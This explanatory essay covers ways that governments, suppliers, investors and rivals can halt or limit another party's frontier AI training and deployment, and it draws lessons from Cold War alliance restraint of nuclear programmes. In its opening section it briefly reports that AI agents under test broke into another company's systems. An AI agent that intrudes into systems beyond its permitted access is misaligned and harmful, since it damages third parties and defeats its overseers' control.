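# How One Party Can Restrain Another's Risky AI Training or Deployment

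## The parties, the stages of an AI project and what makes a target comply

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Few companies can build one, and most of them are in the United States or China. Many more parties have a stake in the result: the governments these companies operate under, the firms that sell them chips and computing time, their investors and customers, competing developers, and foreign states. Any of these parties may come to believe that a project is too dangerous to continue as planned, but have no say in how the developer runs it. A project can harm them before a product exists. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

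Restraint means an attempt to stop, delay or limit an AI project that someone else runs. The restrainer makes the attempt, and the target runs the project. A lever is anything the restrainer can withhold, impose, offer or reveal that matters to the target. How well a lever works depends largely on the target's outside option, which is what the target can do or obtain elsewhere once the restrainer carries out its threat. A cloud provider's threat to close a developer's account has little effect if the developer can rent the same chips from a competitor the next week.

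Self-restraint is different because it binds only the developer that adopts it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes there only for himself, describes two forms. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by spending the spare months on safety, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. The legal publication Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would do little more than change who is in front, and that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Carlsmith mentions in a footnote, but sets aside, the case in which one actor slows another and keeps going itself. That case matters here because a restrainer may want commercial or military advantage as well as safety, and the target will usually suspect that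 it does.

A party that wants to restrain another's AI project rarely has a law made for that purpose. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a halt or when operation may resume. Most attempts at restraint therefore rely on older tools, such as supply contracts, board seats or trade law.

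### What each party can use

The table sets out the usual relationships. The entries are typical levers, and a given restrainer may have only some of them.

| Restrainer | Can withhold | Can impose | Can offer | Can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Intelligence, military support, joint projects | Loss of standing in the alliance | Security guarantees, shared technology | The target's plans, to other allies |
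| Supplier | Chips, cloud computing, access to a model | Terms of use | Priority supply, better prices | Unusual orders or workloads |
| Customer | Revenue | Conditions of purchase | A long contract | Faults it met in use |
| Investor | The next round of funding | Board votes, conditions on capital | Money for safety work | What management told it, within the limits of confidentiality |
| Regulator | Licences and approvals | Fines, reporting duties, orders to halt | Legal certainty | Findings of an investigation |
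| Competitor | Cooperation, shared research | Lawsuits | A matching pause | Dangers it found in its own models |
| Rival state | Trade, materials, market access | Sanctions, sabotage, force | A reciprocal limit | Intelligence about the project |

One party often has several of these relationships with the target at once. A large cloud company may rent chips to a developer, own part of it and sell a competing model, so cutting the developer off would hurt the company's investment but help its product. A competitor has the fewest ways to influence the target because it supplies the target with almost nothing. The most valuable thing it can offer is usually a conditional pause, a halt to its own work that holds only if named others halt too.

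### From chips to open weights

The stage that a project has reached decides what any of these levers can still achieve.

*Chips.* A few factories make almost all high-end AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. Before delivery, a supplier can refuse the sale or a government can block it. After delivery, the restrainer has to find the hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. He thinks newly made chips are considerably easier to track than chips buyers already hold, and that wide dispersal of hardware might be irreversible in practice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" on large training runs. It seeks control before training begins, at the factory, in distribution, and at the point where users get access to the hardware.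 Some of its mechanisms, especially modifications to the chips, are not ready for use.

*Cluster.* The developer, or a cloud company working for it, joins thousands of chips into a cluster. Satellite images and power infrastructure can reveal the site. The operator can switch the cluster off, and inspectors can confirm that it has no power, though Barnett treats this as a last resort because it ends harmless uses along with dangerous ones. The shutdown is also easy to reverse, since the chips work again when the power returns. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers hold large training runs in specific data centres, with a direct line to an operator who can shut the hardware down at the developer's request. An outside restrainer would need a contract or a law to make that request itself.

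*Pretraining.* A training run is the computation that produces a model or adds to its abilities. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data and stores them as numbers called weights. Halting the run at this stage prevents the model from gaining new abilities but destroys very little, because developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout the run and can resume from the latest one. The delay lasts as long as the restrainer can keep the halt in place.

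In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards success, which strengthens skills such as reasoning and programming. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that computing power for techniques used after pretraining had grown much faster than for pretraining itself, so a restrainer that watches only pretraining will miss a growing part of the work. Stopping this stage prevents further gains, but the developer still has the pretrained weights and can start again from them.

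*Internal deployment.* A developer can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes developers that have already done so, sometimes for a long time, and that may have strong reasons to keep their best future systems entirely internal. This is in one respect still a good stage at which to stop a model, because the developer holds every authorised copy and no outside customer depends on it. But outsiders may not know the model exists. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems a company has, what they can do or how staff use them. Regulators need this information for oversight, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. The same paper calls internal use "upstream" of release, because a company that uses its best model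 for AI research is already shaping the models it will sell later.

Barnett explains that deleting the weights does not solve the problem at this point. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips, and the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer may delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit, works far better for confirming that a cluster is switched off than for confirming that a file no longer exists.

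In a *limited release*, the developer serves the model to chosen customers, normally from computers it controls, and can withdraw access at any time. If it has given partners the weights, authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but checking that nobody made another copy is extremely difficult.

*General release.* The developer can still shut off access as long as the public reaches the model through the developer's own service. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after a US government order. But nobody can take back what users have already made with a model, such as business software or hacking tools. A halt also becomes more disruptive as firms and public bodies come to rely on the service.

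*Open weights.* An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. After such a release, or after a leak, the developer can no longer retire the systems that others build on the model, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* points out. Barnett lists the release of a catastrophically dangerous model among the events that are almost impossible to reverse. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that running an open model on a large scale still takes specialised hardware, usually in central clusters, that most actors cannot afford. For now, the hosts of that hardware can refuse to serve those actors, but this control would be lost if people learned to run large models across a true peer-to-peer network.

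### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Training is easier to prevent than use, mainly because it takes far more chips. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual AI chips) for training and afterwards run on a single cluster of only a few. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, on which he draws, gives tens of thousands for training and a few dozen for each running copy. If training took 40,000 GPUs and each copy took 40, figures chosen only for illustration, the training hardware could run a thousand copies, and anyone with 40 GPUs and a copy of the weights could run one. A restrainer therefore has to watch a few very large sites to prevent training, but every small site to prevent use.

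Barnett therefore builds his plan around training. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute (the processing power used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP). They would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Existing models would stay in service, which makes the plan politically easier. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, states would have to control what even small clusters run, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult. That is his judgement, and he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours forestalling advanced AI altogether, but the gap in chip numbers does not depend on that judgement.

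The gap is not fixed, though. Some models perform better when they compute for longer over each answer. If developers rely on this more, each copy will need more chips and fewer copies can run at once, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Serious use would then move back towards large clusters, which would help a restrainer who wants to limit it.

It would also weaken limits on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that ability increasingly comes from how people run a model, through repeated attempts, longer reasoning, and software that lets the model use tools. By Ansari's account, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 if extra compute in use makes up the difference. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra duties at 10^25 FLOP of training, so the model trained with less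 compute would fall below it. None of the threshold rules that Ansari compares imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

Better algorithms have the same effect. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that is ten times too large for a legal limit today would fit under it in about two years at the low estimate, or about seven months at the high one. A limit on training therefore has to come down over time to keep out the same abilities.

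A restrainer could instead try to control use directly. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or block it, and finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. None is adequate against a state that deploys the model itself and has the means to cheat, and anyone able to retrain the weights can remove the controls built into the model. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm from systems already in use and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agents and physically harmful systems mostly lacked a technical means of halting them, while cases of economic, informational and societal harm mostly lacked the legal authority to do so. The percentage is rough, because two language models coded the incidents and reported incidents are not a random sample.

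### Three responses to a rival's coming deployment

Suppose a state has convincing evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state can let the rival proceed, seek an agreement before deployment, or try coercion.

Acquiescence avoids a fight but lets the rival decide which safety precautions to take and what to use the system for. Great powers dislike acquiescing but have done it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviets wanted them. An agreement beforehand could settle which tests the system must pass and what its owner may use it for. Each side would then need some assurance that the other will keep its word once the system works, and such agreements are weakest at providing it. Coercion through sanctions, sabotage or military force needs nobody's consent, but it tends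 to delay a determined rival rather than stop it, and each failed step makes a harsher one more likely, up to open war.

An agreement seems the least bad of these options when the parties can verify compliance. In practice, states combine the options. The prospect of sanctions can bring a target to negotiate, and inspections can make it safe to lift the sanctions. All of this depends on the restrainer knowing how far the rival has progressed, and states have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals before. Companies face a milder version of the same choice. A developer can accept a competitor's launch, propose a joint limit, or go to a regulator or a court.

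### When a target complies

A simple inequality captures what coercion and inducement have to achieve. The target stops if

G − pC < S

where G is what the target gains from proceeding, p is the probability that the restrainer sees the breach and carries out its threat, C is the loss that the target then suffers, and S is the value of stopping, with any inducements included. The left side is what the target can expect from going ahead.

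As an illustration with invented numbers, let G = 10, S = 4, C = 12 and p = 0.6. Going ahead is worth 10 − 0.6 × 12 = 2.8, which is less than 4, so the target stops. If an outside option replaces a share r of the target's loss, C falls to (1 − r)C. With r = 0.5, going ahead is worth 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 6.4, so the target proceeds. The restrainer could still succeed by making stopping more attractive, with an S above 6.4. Better surveillance alone would not be enough, because even at p = 1 the target would get 4 from proceeding, the same as from stopping. At p = 0.6, the threat fails as soon as the target can replace one sixth of its loss.

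The probability p is the chance that the restrainer notices a breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If it notices three breaches in four and acts on four out of five of those, p is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which examines a proposal for states to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, gives a checklist that covers both parts. The restrainer needs a red line that it can communicate and monitor, and that the target must cross to reach the forbidden result. It also needs the capability and the will to act. The loss has to outweigh the target's net gain, and the target has to respond to gains and losses at all. The target decides by its own estimates, so a leadership that expects AI to bring lasting dominance will put G so high that few threats can match it, even if outsiders think the expectation absurd.

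MIRI also separates denial, which makes the forbidden project fail, from punishment, which makes the target worse off even if the project succeeds. Denial alone can take away only the gain from the project. In the example, C would then be 10, so going ahead would be worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, and the target would be indifferent between going ahead and stopping. To make the target prefer stopping, the restrainer must make failure more likely, offer more for stopping, or add punishment, which brings a greater risk of escalation between states.

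The restrainer's will to carry out a threat depends on its own position, so the second condition is that carrying out the threat must harm the restrainer less than holding back would. A supplier that would lose a third of its revenue by cutting off a developer must believe that the developer's project threatens it with something worse. If it clearly doesn't, the target will expect a bluff. In the example, with p at 0.2 and no outside option, going ahead is worth 7.6, and the size of the threatened loss hardly matters.

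The credibility of a threat also depends on the stage of the project. Before training, cutting off chips may prevent all of the harm. After the developer has published the weights, the same measure is as burdensome for the restrainer as before and prevents none of the harm from that model, although it may still deter the next one. A credible threat can therefore become empty within months, even if nothing changes for the restrainer. The target must also believe that stopping will spare it. If it expects sanctions whatever it does, S shrinks and compliance becomes pointless.

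### Whether restraint is worth having

Carlsmith argues that because safety research takes time, someone has to be able to hold back the next generation of AI systems if it could kill or disempower humanity and researchers do not yet know how to make it safe. He calls developing this ability "building the brakes". The argument is strongest as a case for having the brakes available to use if the evidence of danger grows.

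Delay would postpone the benefits of safe advanced AI, which might cure diseases and reduce other threats. Carlsmith assumes a background risk of death of 0.75 per cent a year for each person, and a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year of delay would need to cut the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

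Carlsmith also disputes the common belief that competitors are bound to race. In his example, a country puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The country does better to rush if its rival rushes, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk and may well not be worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to defect whatever the other does. In the inequality, S rises when others stop. The example assumes, as Carlsmith acknowledges, that leaders believe in the danger. A leader who does not may rush whatever anyone else does.

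The main objection is that serious restraint will not happen, or will not hold, especially between states that distrust each other. Carlsmith shares much of this doubt, but argues that political will could change quickly once AI visibly transforms daily life, and that even a few years of restraint would be valuable. Algorithms are the harder problem, because research on them needs no conspicuous factory or power station. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If the leader paused and research elsewhere continued at that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this research, but AI systems that do research themselves could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could hold back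 the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, but that unverifiable research may cause a pause of decades to fail.

If restraint succeeds, he worries most that it could concentrate power. A regulator within one country can approve models without building any, as an aviation authority certifies aircraft that others make. Rival states have no such neutral body between them, and an inspector who reads a developer's safety case might take the developer's most valuable secrets back to their own country.

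## How states have restrained their allies

Some of the best-documented attempts by governments to stop each other's dangerous projects took place between allies. Alliance restraint is one ally's effort to keep another from a risky military or weapons policy. The restrainer will not attack the target and wants to keep working with it, so it has to use what the target needs as leverage. Most of the research concerns decisions to go to war or to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes are the closer comparison with AI, because they take equipment, specialists and years of work before they produce anything, and a restrainer can intervene at several points.

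### Entrapment and abandonment

A state in an alliance risks entrapment, where its partner drags it into a war over interests it does not share, and abandonment, where its partner fails to help when it is attacked. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes a tension between the two risks. If a state promises firm support, its partner has little reason to look for other allies, but also little reason to be careful. If the state keeps its promise vague, its partner has to be more cautious and may start to wonder whether the alliance is worth keeping.

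A state can restrain an ally by threatening not to use force on the ally's behalf, which works because the ally fears abandonment. Snyder points out that a weak, ambiguous commitment therefore gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, although a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over an enemy. A state that has signed an unconditional guarantee has given away much of its leverage over the ally before any disagreement begins.

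How far a state can restrain an ally depends partly on which of them needs the alliance more. Before the First World War, France enlarged its own commitment to keep Russia close, but extracted a firmer commitment from Britain. Snyder attributes the difference to the "balance of dependence", which favoured Russia over France and France over Britain.

Ambiguity is hard to use well, as Britain found in July 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had to restrain France and Russia without losing them, and deter Germany without provoking it. He gave Germany a clear warning too late to affect its decisions. Snyder notes that historians disagree about whether a plain statement that Britain would fight, or that it would not, would have prevented the war.

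The United States had an easier task after 1945. Its West European allies had no other protector, so it had less reason than Grey to fear losing them. Still, although it hardly needed their armies for its own defence, it did need to keep Western Europe out of Soviet control, so carrying out a threat to abandon the region would have hurt the United States too. Snyder's *Alliance politics* examines twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. There were several great powers then, and an unhappy ally could change sides, so these episodes are weaker evidence about alliances in which one member is much stronger than the rest.

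### Why the stronger ally often fails

Stronger states sometimes fail to restrain their allies. In 1956 the United States opposed a British and French attack on Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal, but the two countries invaded anyway, together with Israel. Pressman argues in *Warring Friends* that a strong state must mobilise its power to restrain an ally, which means committing resources to the particular dispute, but that it often relies on argument alone. The United States mobilised its power only after the invasion, when it withheld financial help while the pound was falling, and Britain withdrew.

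According to Pressman, a powerful ally uses its power to restrain a partner when the partner has not deceived it about the policy in question, its own leaders agree on restraint, and the effort serves its highest security objectives. It may also have to create an alternative to the policy it wants to block. The same conditions apply when a weaker ally tries to restrain a stronger one, but the stronger ally then uses its power to ignore the attempt.

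The Gulf War of 1991 met all of these conditions. Iraq was firing missiles at Israel, and the United States feared that Israeli retaliation would break up its coalition against Iraq. American leaders agreed that winning the war was their top priority. Israel held back after they combined inducements with threats and gave it a substitute for its own attack. They sent Patriot air-defence missiles and used coalition aircraft to hunt the Iraqi launchers.

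Pressman examines six American attempts to restrain Israel. Three succeeded, in 1973, 1977 and 1991. Kennedy failed to stop Israel's nuclear programme, and later attempts to stop the 1967 war and the 1982 invasion of Lebanon also failed. This count is generous because Pressman calls an attempt successful if the target modifies its policy or accepts a substitute, even if it does not drop the policy. By that standard, getting a developer to postpone a release by a month would count as a success.

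Six American-Israeli episodes and four Anglo-American ones are also too few to rule out other explanations. *Leashes or lemmings?* (Pressman 2002), the doctoral thesis that preceded the book, attributed success to a combination of capabilities, interests and communication. The later emphasis on mobilisation is plausible, but a historian who knows how a dispute ended can easily find signs of unity or division in the government that won or lost it.

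### The statistical evidence

Larger samples can show whether restraint extends beyond a few memorable cases. *To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds 2014) begins with a game between three states: a challenger that makes a demand, the target of that demand, and the target's ally. The alliance affects both how much the challenger demands and how the target responds. If the target values the alliance highly, its ally's advice to settle can persuade it to concede.

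The reasoning is the same as in the compliance condition G − pC < S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resisting is worth 5 to a state and conceding is worth 4, so on its own the state resists. Its ally then advises it to concede, and there is a 50% chance that the ally will leave if the state ignores the advice. If the alliance is worth 3 to the state, the value of resisting falls to 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and the state concedes. If the alliance is worth only 1, resisting is still worth 4.5, and the state resists despite the advice.

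The statistical analysis of disputes in the article supports the model. But private advice seldom leaves a record that researchers can code across many disputes, so these tests must infer much of it from the alliances themselves. Alliances can also prevent war by deterring attackers. *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, a later article on the same question, cites consistent findings that defence pacts deter conflict, alongside several studies that find a restraining effect. A low rate of war among allied states could therefore come from either deterrence or restraint.

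American sanctions have had a poor record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions has been more successful at preventing programmes from starting. Governments that depend on the United States consider the risk of sanctions and decide against a programme. Only governments with little to lose go ahead, so sanctions are imposed on the governments least likely to give in to them.

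The record of imposed sanctions could be misleading because it leaves out the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred. In a hypothetical case, twenty governments consider a nuclear programme, and the threat deters fifteen of them. The other five proceed, the United States sanctions all five, and none gives in. Counting only imposed sanctions would show five failures out of five, although the policy prevented three quarters of the programmes.

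Miller tests the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions. The turning point is the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and Washington began to apply them regularly. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) reports that countries that relied on Washington were less likely to seek the bomb after this policy took effect, and he attributes most of the decline in new programmes to deterrence by sanctions. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the researcher, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple had started one since, a fall from about one every two years to one every fifteen years or more.

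It is less certain how much of the fall sanctions caused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. In an International Security Studies Forum roundtable on *Stopping the Bomb*, the book that grew out of Miller's work, reviewers generally accepted the case for sanctions but raised two omissions. Sarkar and MacDonald thought Miller paid too little attention to suppliers, which began to restrict the nuclear market through the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the same years. Another reviewer argued that the Soviet Union had "colluded" with the United States to stop the spread of the bomb. If so, part of what looks like American leverage came from states having no one else to turn to.

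### West Germany gives up the option

West Germany is the hardest test of restraint by an ally, because it had the industry to build a bomb and, lying in the path of any Soviet attack, an obvious reason to want one. In 1954, as part of the terms for joining NATO, it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. The promise did not rule out getting them in other ways, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted to keep that option. Reports in 1956 that Washington was considering large troop cuts made him doubt American protection. His government then negotiated with France and Italy about producing nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and ended the nuclear part of the arrangement.

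Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that American protection alone did not end West Germany's interest in a bomb, because a protected state may always doubt its protector. The United States also had to make its protection conditional. It threatened to withdraw that protection if West Germany insisted on nuclear weapons, and assured West Germany that it would continue if West Germany complied. Gerzhoy calls this combination alliance coercion.

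Washington's main leverage was its ability to withdraw its army from Germany, where it had more than 200,000 soldiers for much of this period. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a treaty of cooperation with de Gaulle, who wanted a Europe less dependent on the United States. The Kennedy administration made clear that American protection would not continue as before if Bonn relied on France. The West German parliament added a preamble to the treaty reaffirming the country's ties to NATO, and in August Bonn signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty despite its reservations.

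West Germany had good reason to take the threat of American troop withdrawals seriously. Neither France nor Britain could replace the American forces. The United States also had its own reasons to bring troops home, because keeping them in Europe was expensive and influential senators wanted reductions. A complete withdrawal was hard to imagine because it would have endangered American interests in Europe, but a large cut was quite believable and enough to frighten West Germany.

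The United States also offered West Germany substitutes for a national nuclear arsenal. One was the multilateral force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, which would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson let the plan lapse. From late 1966, West Germany instead had a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discussed nuclear policy but did not control the weapons. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975, giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, alone or with partners. It kept its civil nuclear industry, and American troops remained in the country.

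American pressure narrowed what any West German government could do, but an election probably decided when Bonn signed the treaty. The previous government had put the decision off, and Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, became chancellor a month before the signing.

### South Korea and Taiwan stop, for a time

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn an infantry division of about 20,000 soldiers from his country. He needed plutonium, so his government arranged to buy a French plant that could separate it from used reactor fuel. American officials grew suspicious in late 1974. They put pressure on South Korea, on France, and on Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor. South Korea risked losing the finance for its next American reactor, and by the end of 1975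 American diplomats were warning that the whole relationship, including security ties, was in danger. South Korea cancelled the purchase of the French plant in January 1976.

The United States had found a bottleneck before anyone built the plant. It also dealt with the supplier, so Seoul could not simply wait for the pressure to ease and order the plant again. But Park remained interested in a bomb. President Carter's 1977 plan to withdraw American ground troops revived the original fear, and some of the research continued until after Park's death in 1979.

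Taiwan had even fewer alternatives, since it faced a nuclear-armed China and was losing diplomatic recognition. It had a research reactor from Canada and was developing ways to separate plutonium. In 1976, under American pressure, its government promised not to acquire reprocessing facilities, and in 1977 the United States made it shut the reactor for a time and dismantle some of the equipment. In 1987, scientists were building a new separation facility. The United States knew because Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in the nuclear institute, was passing information to the CIA. He left the country in January 1988, and the United States had the reactor closed for good.

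Miller treats both countries as support for the argument about dependence. His thesis also helps to explain why they started their programmes. It argues that the threat of sanctions can stop a programme in progress if the government depends on the United States and has underestimated how likely sanctions are. Once Washington corrected that mistake, continuing made little sense. Taiwan's second attempt suggests that a government can make the same mistake again if the threat is not reinforced.

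### France and Israel go ahead

France tested its first nuclear weapon in February 1960. The United States had declined to help build it, but France had its own reactors, uranium and engineers, so the refusal could only slow the work. American financial pressure during the Suez crisis had also persuaded many French leaders that they could not rely on the United States when French and American interests differed.

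A threat to withdraw protection would have been especially awkward to carry out against France. American forces in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army, so they protected France whether or not Washington approved of French policy. In 1966 de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command and told American troops to leave France, yet France kept most of the protection. A restrainer has little leverage from a benefit it cannot withhold from one party without also withholding it from others.

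Israel was a smaller and more vulnerable state, yet the United States failed to restrain it too. France had helped Israel build a reactor at Dimona, and the United States recognized its purpose only in late 1960, when construction was well advanced. Kennedy pressed for inspections and warned in 1963 that American support could be in serious jeopardy if he could not get reliable information. Israel let American scientists visit, but restricted their visits so that they did not find the underground plant for separating plutonium. Israel depended far less on American arms then than it did later.

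That dependence later grew, but by then Washington was unwilling to use it. In 1968, officials in the Johnson administration wanted to sell Israel Phantom fighter aircraft only if it signed the NPT, but Johnson approved the sale without that condition. In 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an informal understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing. The case had all the obstacles in Pressman's account: deception, a divided administration and competing priorities. The understanding did limit the damage, because an undeclared arsenal put less pressure on neighbouring states to respond.

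### How far alliances prevent proliferation

In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) doubts that alliance ties deserve so much credit. The book studies West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail, and five other allies more briefly. It finds that preventing an ally from starting a nuclear programme is easier than stopping one that has begun. Much of this prevention comes from stationing American troops near the ally, which makes the promise of protection believable. Coercion has contributed less than many scholars assume. When an ally did reverse course, its economic or technological reliance on the United States usually mattered more than military threats.

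Coercing an ally is difficult because it usually wants nuclear weapons out of fear of abandonment, and a threat to abandon it confirms that fear. The ally may then comply in public and work faster in secret. South Korea's programme under Park began after one American withdrawal and revived with the prospect of another, which roughly fits this argument.

Gerzhoy answers that coercion includes an assurance. A threat of abandonment can work if the ally believes that complying will secure its protection, but it backfires if the ally expects to lose that protection anyway. Miller (2024) likewise credits a combination of coercion and reassurance for Washington's generally effective handling of its allies' doubts. The West German case fits this explanation well. The South Korean case is inconclusive because the United States put both reactor finance and the security relationship at risk, and nobody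 can say which persuaded Park.

Miller and Lanoszka both find that sanctions work mainly before a programme starts, and both treat dependence as the decisive condition. They disagree about which kind of dependence makes restraint effective. Lanoszka's answer is more encouraging for a restrainer with no army abroad, such as a chip supplier.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is that restraint depends on whether the target can replace what the restrainer supplies. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan gave way because they could not replace what the United States might withdraw, while France went ahead because it could do without most of it. The restrainer's size matters less than what it supplies. A government that gets nearly all its advanced chips from one source can be pressured over them even if it is rich and well armed. The restrainer also has to deal with other suppliers,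 as Washington did with Paris and Ottawa. Bell (2023) lists collaboration with the Soviet Union in building the nonproliferation regime, and the use of leverage over civilian nuclear energy, among the American policies that worked. An AI restrainer whose main rival is eager to supply the target will have much less leverage.

A credible threat is easier to make before the project begins. Under American laws passed in the 1970s, governments knew in advance what they would lose by pursuing a nuclear programme, and presidents who might prefer to ignore one had less freedom to do so. Presidents still had some discretion. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, then resumed aid in 1981 because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan kept enriching uranium. A government that says it will stop dangerous AI projects will probably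 make similar exceptions if it cares more about keeping its lead over a competitor.

Compliance also has to bring relief from the pressure. According to a 2019 commentary published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the United States had become unable to offer this. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the first Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and an invasion followed in 2003. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under an agreement that the United States did not fully honour, and that North Korea also undermined with a secret enrichment programme. If a developer paused and lost its chip supply anyway, it would conclude that compliance does not bring relief, and so would other developers watching.

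The clearest difference between the South Korean and Israeli cases is how early the United States detected the project. American officials could stop South Korea's plant while it existed only in a contract, but they could do little about Israel's reactor, which was nearly complete when they found it. In AI, the equivalent time to detect a project is before or during training, when the restrainer can still look for large orders of chips or electricity. These orders show a project's size but little about its purpose, so the restrainer will also need people who know what the developer is training, like the informant inside the institute who revealed Taiwan's second attempt.

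Finally, the target needs a substitute for what it gives up. West Germany received protection and a say in nuclear planning. A country that agreed not to train its own frontier model might ask for guaranteed access to an ally's model, a share of computing power and a role in deciding how the ally tests new systems. Such an offer revives the fear of abandonment, because the ally could withdraw access. Cutting off access even once in a dispute gives every customer a reason to want its own model, and the more often a supplier does this, the harder its allies will try to reduce their dependence on it.

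### Where AI is different

Governments owned their nuclear weapons programmes, so once Park had given in, his government could cancel the French plant. Companies own most frontier AI projects, and an ally's government may agree to a restraint that it has no legal power to impose on them. This will probably be common, since few of the AI rules that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping. But companies are more exposed in one way, because they need investors, customers and cloud providers, any of whom can act without a treaty. Companies can also move staff and computing to a friendlier country, which a national weapons laboratory could not.

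Diplomacy has less time to work when model weights can be copied. Washington had more than a year between its first suspicions about South Korea and the cancellation of the plant. A training run may take only a few months, and sending one terabyte of the resulting weights over a ten-gigabit connection takes roughly thirteen minutes. Taiwan could resume its plutonium work only by building another facility, which took time and gave the CIA a chance to detect it. A developer that had secretly kept its weights could resume using the model as soon as it had enough chips, and anyone who had stolen the weights would not need to train a model.

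Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its economic benefits. A bomb costs a great deal and earns nothing, so a state that feels safe without one has little reason to build it. West Germany could renounce nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power because the NPT prohibited only the weapons. A frontier model may use the same weights to write software, speed up research and help plan cyberattacks. A security guarantee does not compensate a company for lost revenue, or a government for the growth it expected from AI. Any offer in exchange for restraint would have to include a share of the economic benefits, and could become more expensive as models improve.

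The comparison is weakest when the strongest ally runs the most dangerous project. American allies could accept a nuclear monopoly within the alliance because the American arsenal protected them. An ally's AI system would not protect them in this way if its own makers could not control it. Weaker allies would then have to restrain the stronger one, and the record of such attempts is not good. France, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Turkey all tried in different ways to stop the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory, but the United States invaded from Kuwait instead.

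Britain had more success in 1954, when French forces were under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. The United States was willing to intervene only if Britain joined in, so it stayed out when Britain refused. In 2003, by contrast, it had not made its own action conditional on Turkey's participation. The nearest equivalent in AI is an input that the leading country cannot replace in time. Allied countries hold some of these, since chip factories in Taiwan, memory makers in South Korea and a Dutch producer of chip-making machines all supply American developers. But their governments also rely on the United States for defence, so any threat to withhold these supplies would invite a larger threat in return.

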